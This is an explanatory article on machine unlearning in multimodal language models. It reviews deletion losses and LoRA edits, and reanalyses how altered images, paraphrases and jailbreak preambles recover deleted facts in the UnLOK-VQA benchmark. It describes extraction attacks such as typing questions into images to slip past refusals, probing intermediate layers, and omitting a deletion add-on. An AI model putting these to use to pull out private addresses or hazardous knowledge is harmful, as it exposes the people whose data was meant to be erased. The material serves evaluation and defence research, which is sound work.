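# Machine unlearning of sensitive information in multimodal language models: why combined image and text inputs can make extraction easier

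## What does it mean to make a model that reads images forget something?

A multimodal language model, which many papers call a vision-language model, takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train such models on very large collections of web text and captioned pictures, and some of that information ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A user may then be able to extract it by asking a question. Machine unlearning, or deletion, means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed most of the common methods on text-only models and later adapted them to models that also read images.

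### One question, asked by name and by photograph

Suppose a training set contained the profile of an invented woman, Mara Ellingsen. The profile consists of a portrait and a few sentences, one of which gives her home as Tromsø. A user who wants to know where she lives can ask in two ways.

The user can type a question with her name in it. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between the vectors, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, treat these feed-forward networks as the place where the model stores knowledge. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability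 to every possible next token. If training left the fact in the weights, the model assigns "Tromsø" a high probability.

The user can instead upload the portrait and ask where the person in the picture lives, without giving a name. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the photo into small patches and turns them into vectors that describe what is visible. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they belong to a different numerical space, so a small network called the projector maps them into the language model's input space. The resulting image tokens, often several hundred for one picture, join the tokens of the typed question in the input sequence. The same layers then process the sequence as before, but they have to identify the person from the face (the entity recognition step) before they can retrieve the address. Some models connect the vision encoder to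 the language model differently, such as Llama-3.2-Vision, which brings the image vectors in through extra attention layers inside the language model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, write such a pair of questions formally. A fact is a triple $k = (E, r, o)$ of an entity, a relation and an answer, here (Mara Ellingsen, place of residence, Tromsø). From it they build

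$$Q_T = G_T(E, r), \qquad Q_M = (I_E,\; G_M(E, r)),$$

where $G_T$ produces a text question that names the entity, $I_E$ is an image of the entity, and $G_M$ produces a question that refers to whatever the image shows. Both questions have the answer $o$. Only the way of identifying the subject differs.

A model may be able to answer questions about a person by name but fail to recognise their face. A test with photographs would then show no leak, whether or not the deletion had worked. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore kept only people, landmarks, films and other entities that their models could identify both by name and by image, which left 250 targets. Before any deletion, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 85.1% of the questions about these targets when they were named and 82.6% when they were pictured.

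### What developers want to remove, and why they do not simply retrain

Sensitive information includes personal facts and hazardous knowledge. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a person's address obtained from their picture and a private street address obtained from a photo of the place. Hazardous knowledge includes help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. An address is a single short string, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon is spread over many facts, most of them harmless alone, and it is harder to say where it ends. Some of the research also concerns copyrighted text.

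Developers also face legal pressure to make models forget personal facts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as sources of a right to be forgotten, which lets people ask for their data to be deleted.

Ideally, developers would remove the sensitive material from the training data and train a new model on the rest, because a model cannot memorise data it was not trained on. But training a large model is very expensive, and deletion requests arrive at different times. Filtering the data is also difficult. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* that the training text runs to trillions of tokens, so developers struggle even to establish what it contains. People working with a model that another company released usually do not have the training data at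 all. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute for retraining, which remains the standard for judging it.

### The definition, with its two sets

Unlearning starts from a model trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_F$ contains the examples whose content the model should forget, and the retain set $D_R$ contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. In the strict definition, which Zhang and colleagues use, $D_R$ is everything in $D$ outside $D_F$, and the model should end up behaving as if its developers had trained it only on $D_R$.

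Researchers can check this directly only if they have the retrained model to compare with, so many work with invented people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers each, taught them all to a model, and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. They also trained a reference model that had never seen the authors to be removed, which is practical when the profiles are taught in a short extra round of training. They measured how strongly each model favours true answers over false ones on the forget set, then checked whether a statistical test could tell the two models apart. A p-value above 0.05 means that it cannot, which Zhang and colleagues count as meaningful forgetting. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached that threshold, even with only two authors to remove.

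*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to images. Its benchmark has 500 fictitious people, each with a computer-generated face, a profile, seven questions that use the image and seven that use text alone. The forget set is 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. Using invented people keeps the experiment clean, but a fact taught in a brief final round of training may not be stored in the weights the same way as one learned during the original training. Patil and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting only information their model had already learned in pretraining, but this leaves them without a retrained model to compare against.

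In a looser sense of the word, unlearning succeeds once the model stops giving the answer. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which acts on the model's outputs. Suppression is often the only option for what the paper calls latent information, which a model can produce by generalising even though no single training example contained it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned models with a group of retrained models that had never seen the data. It found that output tests systematically overstate success, because the unlearned models' internal representations still differed from those of the retrained ones.

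### Four ways to train a deletion

Most deletion methods continue the model's training with a new loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce. In the four standard losses, the input $x$ is the question, with an image if there is one, and $y$ is the true answer the model should forget. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ gives to $y$ after $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before the deletion, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set written beneath it.

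**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training and makes the true answer less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling, and the weights keep changing, long after the answer has gone. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves briefly and then the model produces gibberish on everything. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, but it does not always help. When Gu and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-9B to remove 5% of a set of fictitious people, the model lost almost all the private details of both the people it was meant to forget and those it was meant to retain. The coherence of its answers fell from 9.25 to 0.61 on a ten-point scale. In a milder run on LLaVA-1.5-7B,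 Liu, Dou and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the forget set and by almost as much, 7.0 points, on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

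The number $\beta > 0$ sets how soon the pressure eases. The added 1 gives the loss a floor, and its effect shows in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $W$ is 1. If $\beta = 1$ and the true answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, $W$ is about 0.02, so that example barely changes the weights any further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

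The usual problem with NPO is that it leaves much of the target knowledge in place and damages other knowledge. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions with images. NPO removed more than any of the other three losses, but accuracy on the facts to be forgotten only fell from 82.6% to 45.2%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 80.8% to 66.1%.

**Preference optimisation with false answers** adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for teaching a model to favour one response over another. The preferred response is an invented false answer $y'$, say that Mara Ellingsen lives in Bergen, and the true answer is the rejected one:

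$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Training can therefore satisfy it largely by making the false answer more likely, and leave the true one not far behind. That would fit the results of Liu, Chen and colleagues, in which this method did the least damage to neighbouring facts and also forgot the least, in every setting they compared. For a real person it has a further drawback, since the model then makes false statements about them.

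**Refusal training** teaches the model to answer the unwanted questions with some version of "I don't know", written $y_{\text{idk}}$, and to go on answering the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Some versions omit the second term. The typical failure is that the model refuses questions it should answer. Zhang and colleagues saw models reply that they did not know the answers to common-sense questions. With images, the damage extends to describing what a picture shows. Gu and colleagues tested how well Qwen3.5-9B understood pictures of people, using questions that did not ask for private facts. After unlearning, its score fell from 7.99 to 3.22 out of ten for pictures of the people to be forgotten, and from 7.88 to 4.63 for pictures of everybody else.

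Refusal training also lowers the probability of the true answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of something else. Evidence conflicts on whether the answer can still be extracted. Patil and colleagues recovered most of the answers hidden by training with this kind of loss, whereas Gu and colleagues, using different models and attacks, recovered fewer than one in ten on average.

### LoRA: changing the model through a small addition

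Any of these losses can act on all the weights or on a small part of them. The usual way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way to adapt large language models to new tasks. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learns an addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. An addition of rank 32 has about 262,000 to train, and one of rank one has 8,192. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

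Deletion studies differ widely in the rank of LoRA they use and how much of the model they apply it to, which makes their results hard to compare. Patil and colleagues used rank one in a single layer of the language model, after finding that edits there worked better than edits to the projector. Liu, Chen and colleagues used rank 32 in every part of the model that allowed it, then repeated each deletion while training all the weights. Training all the weights lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts by a further 3.8 to 13.2 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 5.3 to 9.1 points.

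Hu and colleagues list as an advantage of LoRA that subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights. This is a risk for anyone who publishes a deletion. If a developer distributes the old model with a separate deletion add-on, a recipient can leave the add-on out.

### What an image can do for an attacker

An extraction attack is an attempt to recover the deleted information from the model. Images can help in three ways, and a defence against one won't necessarily work against the others.

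An image can point to a fact stored in a model. Nothing in Mara Ellingsen's face indicates Tromsø, so a model shown her portrait has to get that answer from its weights. If deletion has removed the fact, the portrait can't help recover it.

A model can also infer something from an image that it never stored. A snapshot taken outside her front door might show a street sign, a bus stop or a recognisable hillside, and a model that reads signs and knows landscapes could work out the address without any profile of her in its training data. Unlearning her profile would not prevent this. Developers also do not want to remove the skills that make such inferences possible, and a method scores lower on the benchmark that Gu and colleagues used if the unlearned model gets worse at describing pictures.

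Finally, an attacker can write the question into an image, so that it reaches the model through the vision encoder rather than as typed text. This can matter if the model's refusal depends on the question being typed, but it can also make extraction less successful. Gu and colleagues tested this method on the model Gemma4-E4B before any private facts had been deleted. Questions written into images drew out the right keyword in 29% of cases, compared with 79% for typed prompts designed to induce disclosure. A low success rate with this method after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deletion worked, unless one knows the success rate before deletion.

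### What an attacker can reach

Attacks also differ in the access they need. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's weights. Patil and colleagues use the weights to look for traces of the answer in the model's intermediate layers, and to train the model a little further on unrelated data and see whether deleted answers return. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has white-box access and can also try every black-box attack.

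Which defences are useful depends on the type of access an attacker has. Liu, Dou and colleagues included a baseline that left the weights unchanged and began each conversation with an instruction not to give out private information. It preserved the model's other abilities well but was usually among the weakest at hiding the facts. It offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because that person controls the model's instructions.

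Changing the weights avoids that weakness, but the effect depends on which inputs the training uses. In all four losses the image appears only as part of $x$, so a forget set of typed questions about Mara Ellingsen does not directly train how the model responds when someone uploads her portrait. A user can reach the same fact through a name, a photograph or words written in a picture, and deletion training usually covers only one of these.

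## Is deleted information easier to recover when image and question are both varied?

Deletion training usually pairs each fact with one image and one question, but an attacker can use others. Using their benchmark UnLOK-VQA ("unlearning outside knowledge visual question answering"), Patil and colleagues measured how often changing the image, the question or both recovers a deleted answer. Against the simplest kind of deletion, changing the image recovered 32% of the answers, changing the question 39%, and changing both 45.5%.

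The rise from 39% to 45.5% is the evidence that combined attacks are stronger. This evidence is fragile because the paper gives two different figures for changed questions, and because some of the recovered answers may have come from the pictures rather than the model's memory.

### The questions and their variants

Patil and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion weights. They took their questions from OK-VQA, an existing collection of questions about photographs that require both the picture and general knowledge to answer. They kept questions with a one-token answer that the model already knew, which gave them 500 items, each with an image, a question and an answer.

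The items stand in for sensitive facts, on the assumption that a model forgets both kinds of information in the same way, but none of them is private. One item asks what kind of habitat a picture shows, and the answer is "forest". Another asks what issues someone would have bringing a suitcase on a plane, and the answer is "cat", because a cat is lying in the suitcase.

Each item comes with three altered images and three altered questions, all with the same answer as the original.

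| Level | Altered image | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The original with random speckles | The original after an irrelevant opening phrase |
| Medium | The original with one unrelated object painted over | A paraphrase |
| Hard | A new picture, generated from a description of the original | The original after a jailbreak preamble |

A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to give an answer it was trained to withhold. The hard question keeps the original wording and adds a jailbreak, while the hard image replaces the original picture.

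Software produced the altered images and questions, and some of them were faulty. Four research assistants checked a sample of 80 items and found that the answer was still correct for roughly three quarters of these variants. After the researchers removed bad examples by hand, the share was above 90% in a second check, and 100% for the hard images.

The benchmark also includes "neighbourhood" items, whose answers the deletion should not change. Some ask the same question about a picture with a different main object, and so have a different answer. Others ask about another part of the original picture.

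Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, using a rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix in the seventh layer of the language model. Their plain deletion objective, which they describe as equivalent to gradient ascent, uses only the original image and question. It reduced the probability of the true answer by 95.6% on average. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on random other questions and by 5.9 points on the neighbourhood images.

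### What counts as a successful attack

The attacker may produce several candidate answers for each fact, and the attack succeeds if the right one is among them. The number of candidates is the attack budget $B$. For $N$ facts, where $y_i$ is the deleted answer and $C_i$ is the set of candidates for fact $i$,

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,], \qquad |C_i| = B.$$

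The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Patil and colleagues set $B$ to 20 for all their attacks. They give three situations in which several attempts are realistic: the attacker can query the model repeatedly, can act on any candidate that is correct, or owns the data and wants to check that the deletion worked. A data owner already knows the answer and only needs to see whether it appears.

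A budget of 20 makes the measure strict for the defender. Suppose the candidates are independent samples from the model and the model gives the deleted answer with probability $p$ each time. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

The success rate is 33% if $p$ is 2% and 46% if $p$ is 3%. The reported rates of 32% and 45.5% are therefore compatible with a model that gives the deleted answer only two or three times in a hundred attempts. In practice, some facts would leak often and others hardly ever, but a rate of 45.5% does not mean that the model answers almost half the questions when each is asked once.

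Whether 20 attempts are a serious threat depends on the secret. An attacker could check 20 candidate street addresses by hand. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a certain illness, two candidates would always include the right answer, so the measure would be useless.

### Changing one input and changing both

One of the three black-box attacks combines the hard image with the original question, another combines the original image with the hard question, and the third uses the hard version of both. The paper also has four white-box attacks.

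The abstract calls the first two attacks "image-only" and "text-only", which is easy to misread. In the "text-only" attack, the model still sees the original photograph, since a question about the habitat in a picture makes no sense without the picture. The experiment compares changing one part of an image-and-text input with changing both. It includes no comparison between typed questions and questions that use images, so it can't show whether Mara Ellingsen's portrait is a better way to get her address than her name.

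Patil and colleagues repeated the attacks against six deletion objectives. Three were plain deletion, refusal training, and training on a false answer. Two others act on several layers at once. Maximum uncertainty spreads the model's predictions as evenly as possible, and layer suppression keeps the answer out of the most likely tokens. The sixth is plain deletion with lightly altered questions added to the training.

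| Deletion objective | Image changed | Question changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Refusal | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| False answer | 36.6% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Maximum uncertainty | 30.4% | 40.2% | 43.1% |
| Layer suppression | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Plain deletion with altered questions | 20.3% | 23.7% | 32.2% |

In five of the six rows, changing both inputs recovered more answers than changing the question alone, by 2.9 to 8.5 percentage points. The exception is the refusal objective, where changing both recovered 78.9% and changing the question alone recovered 79.3%. Patil and colleagues write that a similar trend holds against the other objectives, but it does not hold for refusal.

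The objective matters far more than the attack. Moving from refusal to layer suppression lowers the combined rate by 63 points. In every row, changing the question recovered more than changing the image. At face value, the wording of the question is the bigger weakness, and a new image adds a little to it.

### Why a second change might help

An edit that a developer fits to a single pair of inputs may act only on pairs that resemble it. In a rank-one LoRA, the factors $B$ and $A$ are a single column $b$ and a single row $a^{\top}$, so a vector $h$ that reaches the weight matrix $W_0$ comes out as

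$$(W_0 + b\,a^{\top})\,h = W_0 h + (a^{\top}h)\,b.$$

The edit always adds the same vector $b$, in an amount set by the single number $a^{\top}h$. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ until the addition suppresses the answer for the original image and question. Now suppose that a new image shifts $h$ by $\delta_I$ and a new question shifts it by $\delta_Q$. If the two shifts simply add up, the amount becomes

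$$a^{\top}h + a^{\top}\delta_I + a^{\top}\delta_Q.$$

When both of the new terms are negative, changing the image or the question weakens the edit, and changing both weakens it more than either change alone. The original weights $W_0$ still contain the knowledge, so the model can produce the deleted answer again.

This is a simplification, because the model processes many vectors for each input, and a shift can also leave $a^{\top}h$ unchanged or increase it. An unfamiliar picture or an odd question may make it harder for the model to retrieve the fact. A second change helps the attacker only if it weakens the edit more than it weakens the model's ability to answer.

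This problem is hard to avoid. An edit that acted on every input would erase unrelated knowledge. Patil and colleagues found that altered versions of a question or image are, on average, closer to the original than the neighbourhood items are. An ideal edit would therefore cover the altered versions and stop before the neighbourhood items, but training on a single pair doesn't show where that boundary lies.

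### Is the difference larger than chance?

With 500 items, a success rate can differ by a few points simply because of which questions happened to be in the set. Treating the two attacks as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between 39.0% and 45.5% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.390 \times 0.610 + 0.455 \times 0.545}{500}} \approx 0.031.$$

The observed gap of 6.5 points is about 2.1 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 12.6 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice as large as reported.

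The same calculation gives a gap of 2.7 standard errors for layer suppression, 3.0 for plain deletion with altered questions, 1.9 for the false-answer objective and 0.9 for maximum uncertainty. All six rows use the same questions, pictures and starting model, so these results are not independent confirmations.

Treating the attacks as independent probably understates the evidence. They target the same 500 facts, and a fact that leaks under one attack is likely to leak under the other, so the difference between them is more precise than the formula implies. A paired test would need the number of facts that each attack recovered and the other missed, but Patil and colleagues report only the totals. The paired counts would also show whether changing both inputs reaches facts that neither single change can reach.

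The number of items is slightly uncertain. With exactly 500 items, every rate would be a multiple of 0.002. The reported rate of 0.455 is not, and neither are many of the others, so the rates must come from a different number of trials. If that number is close to 500, the standard errors hardly change.

### Two figures for the same attack

Patil and colleagues report attack rates for hard questions in both their main results and a breakdown by difficulty, but the two sets of rates differ in all six rows. For plain deletion, the rate is 39.0% in the main results and 46.3% in the breakdown. The higher figure is slightly above the 45.5% they obtained by changing both inputs.

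The table below shows the gain from varying both image and question, which is the combined rate minus the higher of the two single-change rates, in percentage points.

| Deletion objective | Hard questions, main results | Hard questions, breakdown | Gain, main results | Gain, breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 39.0% | 46.3% | +6.5 | −0.8 |
| Refusal | 79.3% | 34.3% | −0.4 | +10.7 |
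| False answer | 42.5% | 47.5% | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 40.2% | 40.6% | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Layer suppression | 10.1% | 14.6% | +5.6 | +1.1 |
| Plain deletion with altered questions | 23.7% | 26.2% | +8.5 | +6.0 |

For the objectives other than refusal, the average gain from changing both inputs falls from 5.9 points to 2.0. Only plain deletion with altered questions still shows a gain of about two standard errors. The gain for refusal increases instead, from the only objective without one in the main results to the largest of all if the breakdown is right.

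The hard-image rates are identical in the two places, so a complete rerun of the experiment does not explain the discrepancy. A single misprint does not explain it either, because the paper reports 10.1% for layer suppression in two tables and 14.6% in two others. One of those tables also gives a hard-image rate of 8.8% for this objective, while the others give 5.8%.

For refusal training, the lower figure for hard questions, 34.3%, fits the other results better. Easy and medium questions recovered 19.6% and 19.8% of the answers, so a rise to 34.3% resembles the pattern for the other objectives, while 79.3% would be a fourfold jump. If 34.3% is correct, changed images are about twice as effective as changed questions against refusal training, which reverses the order in the headline result. For the other objectives, neither figure is obviously wrong.

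The published record does not settle whether changing both inputs beats changing only the question. The abstract that Patil and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 has the same three headline rates, as does the first author's project page, *UnLOK-VQA*, and neither mentions a correction. The dataset and code are public, so another group could rerun the attacks. Until someone does, the answer depends on which of the two columns of numbers is used.

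### How much does the change itself contribute?

Images further from the one an edit was trained on mostly don't recover more answers, though they should if distance is why the edit fails. Against plain deletion, speckled images recovered 29.6% of the answers, images with one object painted over 27.9%, and completely new images 32.0%. Against layer suppression, the rates were 6.2%, 5.9% and 5.8%. Patil and colleagues describe the hard images as significantly more effective, but the differences for these two objectives are well within sampling error.

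One objective, plain deletion, does follow the predicted pattern. With altered questions, recovery was 10.3% for speckled images, 9.8% for painted-over images and 20.3% for new images. The wider training seems to have protected against the small image changes but not the large one.

Against plain deletion, the recovery rate was 35.3% for easy questions, 36.7% for medium ones, and either 39.0% or 46.3% for hard ones, depending on which figure is right. Distance from the original question is a doubtful explanation for the increase at the hard level, because the medium questions change the wording and the hard ones don't. The jailbreak preamble in the hard questions may work by encouraging the model to guess.

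Attacks using speckled images recovered nearly a third of the answers, even though those images are almost the same as the originals. Patil and colleagues do not report the comparable rate for 20 attempts with the original image and question, which could well be high. Plain deletion lowered the probability of the true answer by 95.6%, so an answer that started at 80% would still have a probability of about 3.5%. If that held for every fact, 20 independent samples would recover about half of them with no change to the input. The rate would be lower if deletion had worked completely on some facts and poorly on others.

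So part of the 45.5% probably reflects incomplete deletion and the large number of attempts allowed. The experiment shows that plain deletion leaves some information recoverable, but without the recovery rate for the original image and question, it is unclear how much varying them contributes.

### Pictures that show the answer

A more basic problem with the hard images is that they may display the answer. The researchers generated them with a text-to-image model, and each prompt included the correct answer along with a description of the original photograph, to make sure that the answer would still hold for the new picture.

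The instructions for the habitat question call for a picture to which "forest" is the right answer, and the resulting picture shows a forest. A model can infer the answer from the trees even if no trace of the deleted fact remains in its weights. The suitcase item has the same weakness, since the cat is visible in the picture.

The original photographs also have this flaw, so it affects all three attacks. When only the question changes, the trees are still visible in the photograph. But the combined attack may benefit more, because a generated picture can show the answer more clearly than a cluttered photograph. Some of the gain from changing both inputs could therefore come from the answer being easier to see.

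It is unclear how many of the 500 answers can be read off the image. OK-VQA was designed for questions that need outside knowledge, and the picture alone would not be enough to answer some of them. The human check does not separate these questions from the rest. The research assistants confirmed the answers for all the hard images in their sample, but they chose from answer options and could use general knowledge. Sorting the items by whether the answer is visible and computing a success rate for each group would be an easy improvement on the existing data.

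Only someone who already knows the deleted answer can make the hard images the way the researchers did, because the request to the image generator has to include it. The method therefore suits a data owner checking a deletion, but not a thief trying to learn an unknown address. An outsider could instead take a second photograph of the same person or place, and the generated images reasonably imitate such a photograph only when they don't reveal the answer.

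### Comparing with a model that never knew

Running the same attack on a model that never learned the facts would distinguish recalled answers from inferred ones, but UnLOK-VQA has no such model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the changed-image attack for MLLMU-Bench, the benchmark of invented people, where this comparison is possible. The attack succeeded in 31.2% of cases against a model that had learned all the profiles and in 33.3% against a model that had never seen the profiles in the forget set.

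On its own, a success rate of about a third is therefore not evidence of stored knowledge in that benchmark. The result also does not show that the attack is useless, because the first model had barely learned the facts and there was little to recover. It filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten, compared with 12.5% for the model that had never seen them. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found similarly weak memorisation with MLLMU-Bench. Under their training procedure, the memorisation score was 0.13, below the minimum of 0.15 they required before interpreting a deletion result.

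The same comparison can also confirm a leak. Khan and colleagues trained models on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, deleted some of the questions from the models, and then presented those questions with the answer options in a new order. The unlearned models answered 25% correctly, while a reference model trained without those questions answered 6% correctly. Most of the 25% must therefore come from something the deletion left behind, which the 25% figure alone would not show. The test changed only the text, so it provides no evidence about images, but it includes the kind of control that the UnLOK-VQA rates lack.

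### Does a larger model forget more securely?

Patil and colleagues also compared the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. They applied plain deletion to each, then ran a white-box attack and the attack that varies both the image and the question. Both attacks succeeded less often against the larger model. The researchers suggest that scaling models up could make deletion more robust.

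The comparison covers only two model sizes, and many things other than size could have produced the difference between them. The researchers edited layer 7 of the smaller model and layer 9 of the larger, choosing both layers by trial. Both edits met the same loose standard of reducing the true answer's probability by more than 85%. Above that threshold, small differences in the reduction have large effects when the attacker has 20 attempts. If the answer's probability began at 80%, a 95% reduction leaves a success rate of about 56% under independent sampling, and a 98% reduction leaves about 28%. A slightly more thorough edit in the larger model would therefore produce the same result as an advantage of scale.

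The comparison also covers only one model family and one deletion objective, and the results appear as bars without error estimates. To establish a trend, researchers would need to test several model sizes, match the edits for how completely they suppress the original answer, and run each test more than once. Even then, measuring how well each deleted fact resists extraction would capture only part of the risk, since a larger model may have learned more facts that someone wants to remove.

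## How does a model get from a picture to a stored fact?

UnLOK-VQA does not settle whether a model recalls Mara Ellingsen's address more readily from her portrait or from her name. Other researchers have compared pictures with names in models before any deletion. In most of their tests, models recalled a fact less often from a picture than from a name, and in one set of tests only half as often. An attacker who uses images therefore usually starts at a disadvantage. If images still make extraction easier after a deletion, and the picture does not itself show the answer, the deletion must have weakened recall from names more than recall from pictures.

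### Recall from a name

When a model begins to process the typed sentence "Mara Ellingsen lives in", the vectors for the name's tokens contain little more than which pieces of words they stand for. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add facts about the person to these vectors. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant fact to the last position in the input, where the model produces the next token. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises the research on text models this way.

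In a model that writes one token at a time, each position can draw only on earlier positions. When the model processes the name in this sentence, it has no information yet about which property the sentence concerns. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes reaching the entity and selecting the relation as separate. The early layers retrieve several kinds of facts, and the later layers select the place of residence.

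A feed-forward network can work like a lookup table. In simplified form, it turns a vector $h$ into

$$F(h) = \sum_i \phi(k_i^{\top}h)\,v_i,$$

where each $i$ is one neuron, $k_i$ is the pattern that the neuron responds to, $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the output, and $\phi$ is a function that keeps weak matches close to zero. A neuron whose $k_i$ matches the vector for "Mara Ellingsen" could add a $v_i$ that makes "Tromsø" more likely. In practice, many neurons contribute to one fact.

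Researchers locate these steps with causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model. The clean run gives the right answer. In the corrupted run, they disturb the name until the answer disappears, and in the restored run they disturb it again but put back the clean output of a single component. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a method for editing facts in text models, measures the share of the lost probability that returns:

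$$\text{IE} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the probability of "Tromsø" is 80% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run, the component has an indirect effect (IE) of 0.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was concentrated in layers 2 to 8 and highest in layer 4, while recall in OLMo2 was spread much more widely. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same general region, the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name, even in models that generate text by filling in masked words.

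### Recall from a picture

When a model is given a portrait instead of a name, it has to recognize the person before it can recall facts about them. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) calls this a two-hop problem. Text models face a similar problem with questions such as "Who was the mother of the inventor of transistors?", because they have to identify the inventor before they can look up the mother.

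A model runs its layers once, in a fixed order, for each token it produces. Suppose it identifies the woman in the portrait at layer 18. If the networks that would supply her address from her name are in layers 2 to 8, they have already run and won't run again until the model has produced its next token.

Recognition can take many layers because the projector does not turn a face into anything like the vectors for a name. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared image tokens with the tokens of an equivalent text at each layer. Their similarity rose slowly and peaked in the later layers, after information from the image had already moved to the question's tokens.

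Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had described the two steps a year earlier in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They built PopVQA, a dataset of questions about 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and tested each model only on entities it could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when given the entity's name and 27.6% when given only the picture. For Qwen2-VL, which was trained differently, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, the models often named the person pictured, as though they had completed the first step, recognizing the person, but not the second, recalling the fact.

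To find out when recognition happens, the researchers replaced the image tokens partway through a run with those from a different picture. When they did this at any layer up to 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model always named the entity in the new picture. When they did it later, from around layer 20 of 32, the model named the entity in the original picture instead. By then, the identity had passed from the image tokens to the rest of the input, and few layers remained for recalling anything about it.

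### How much worse is a picture?

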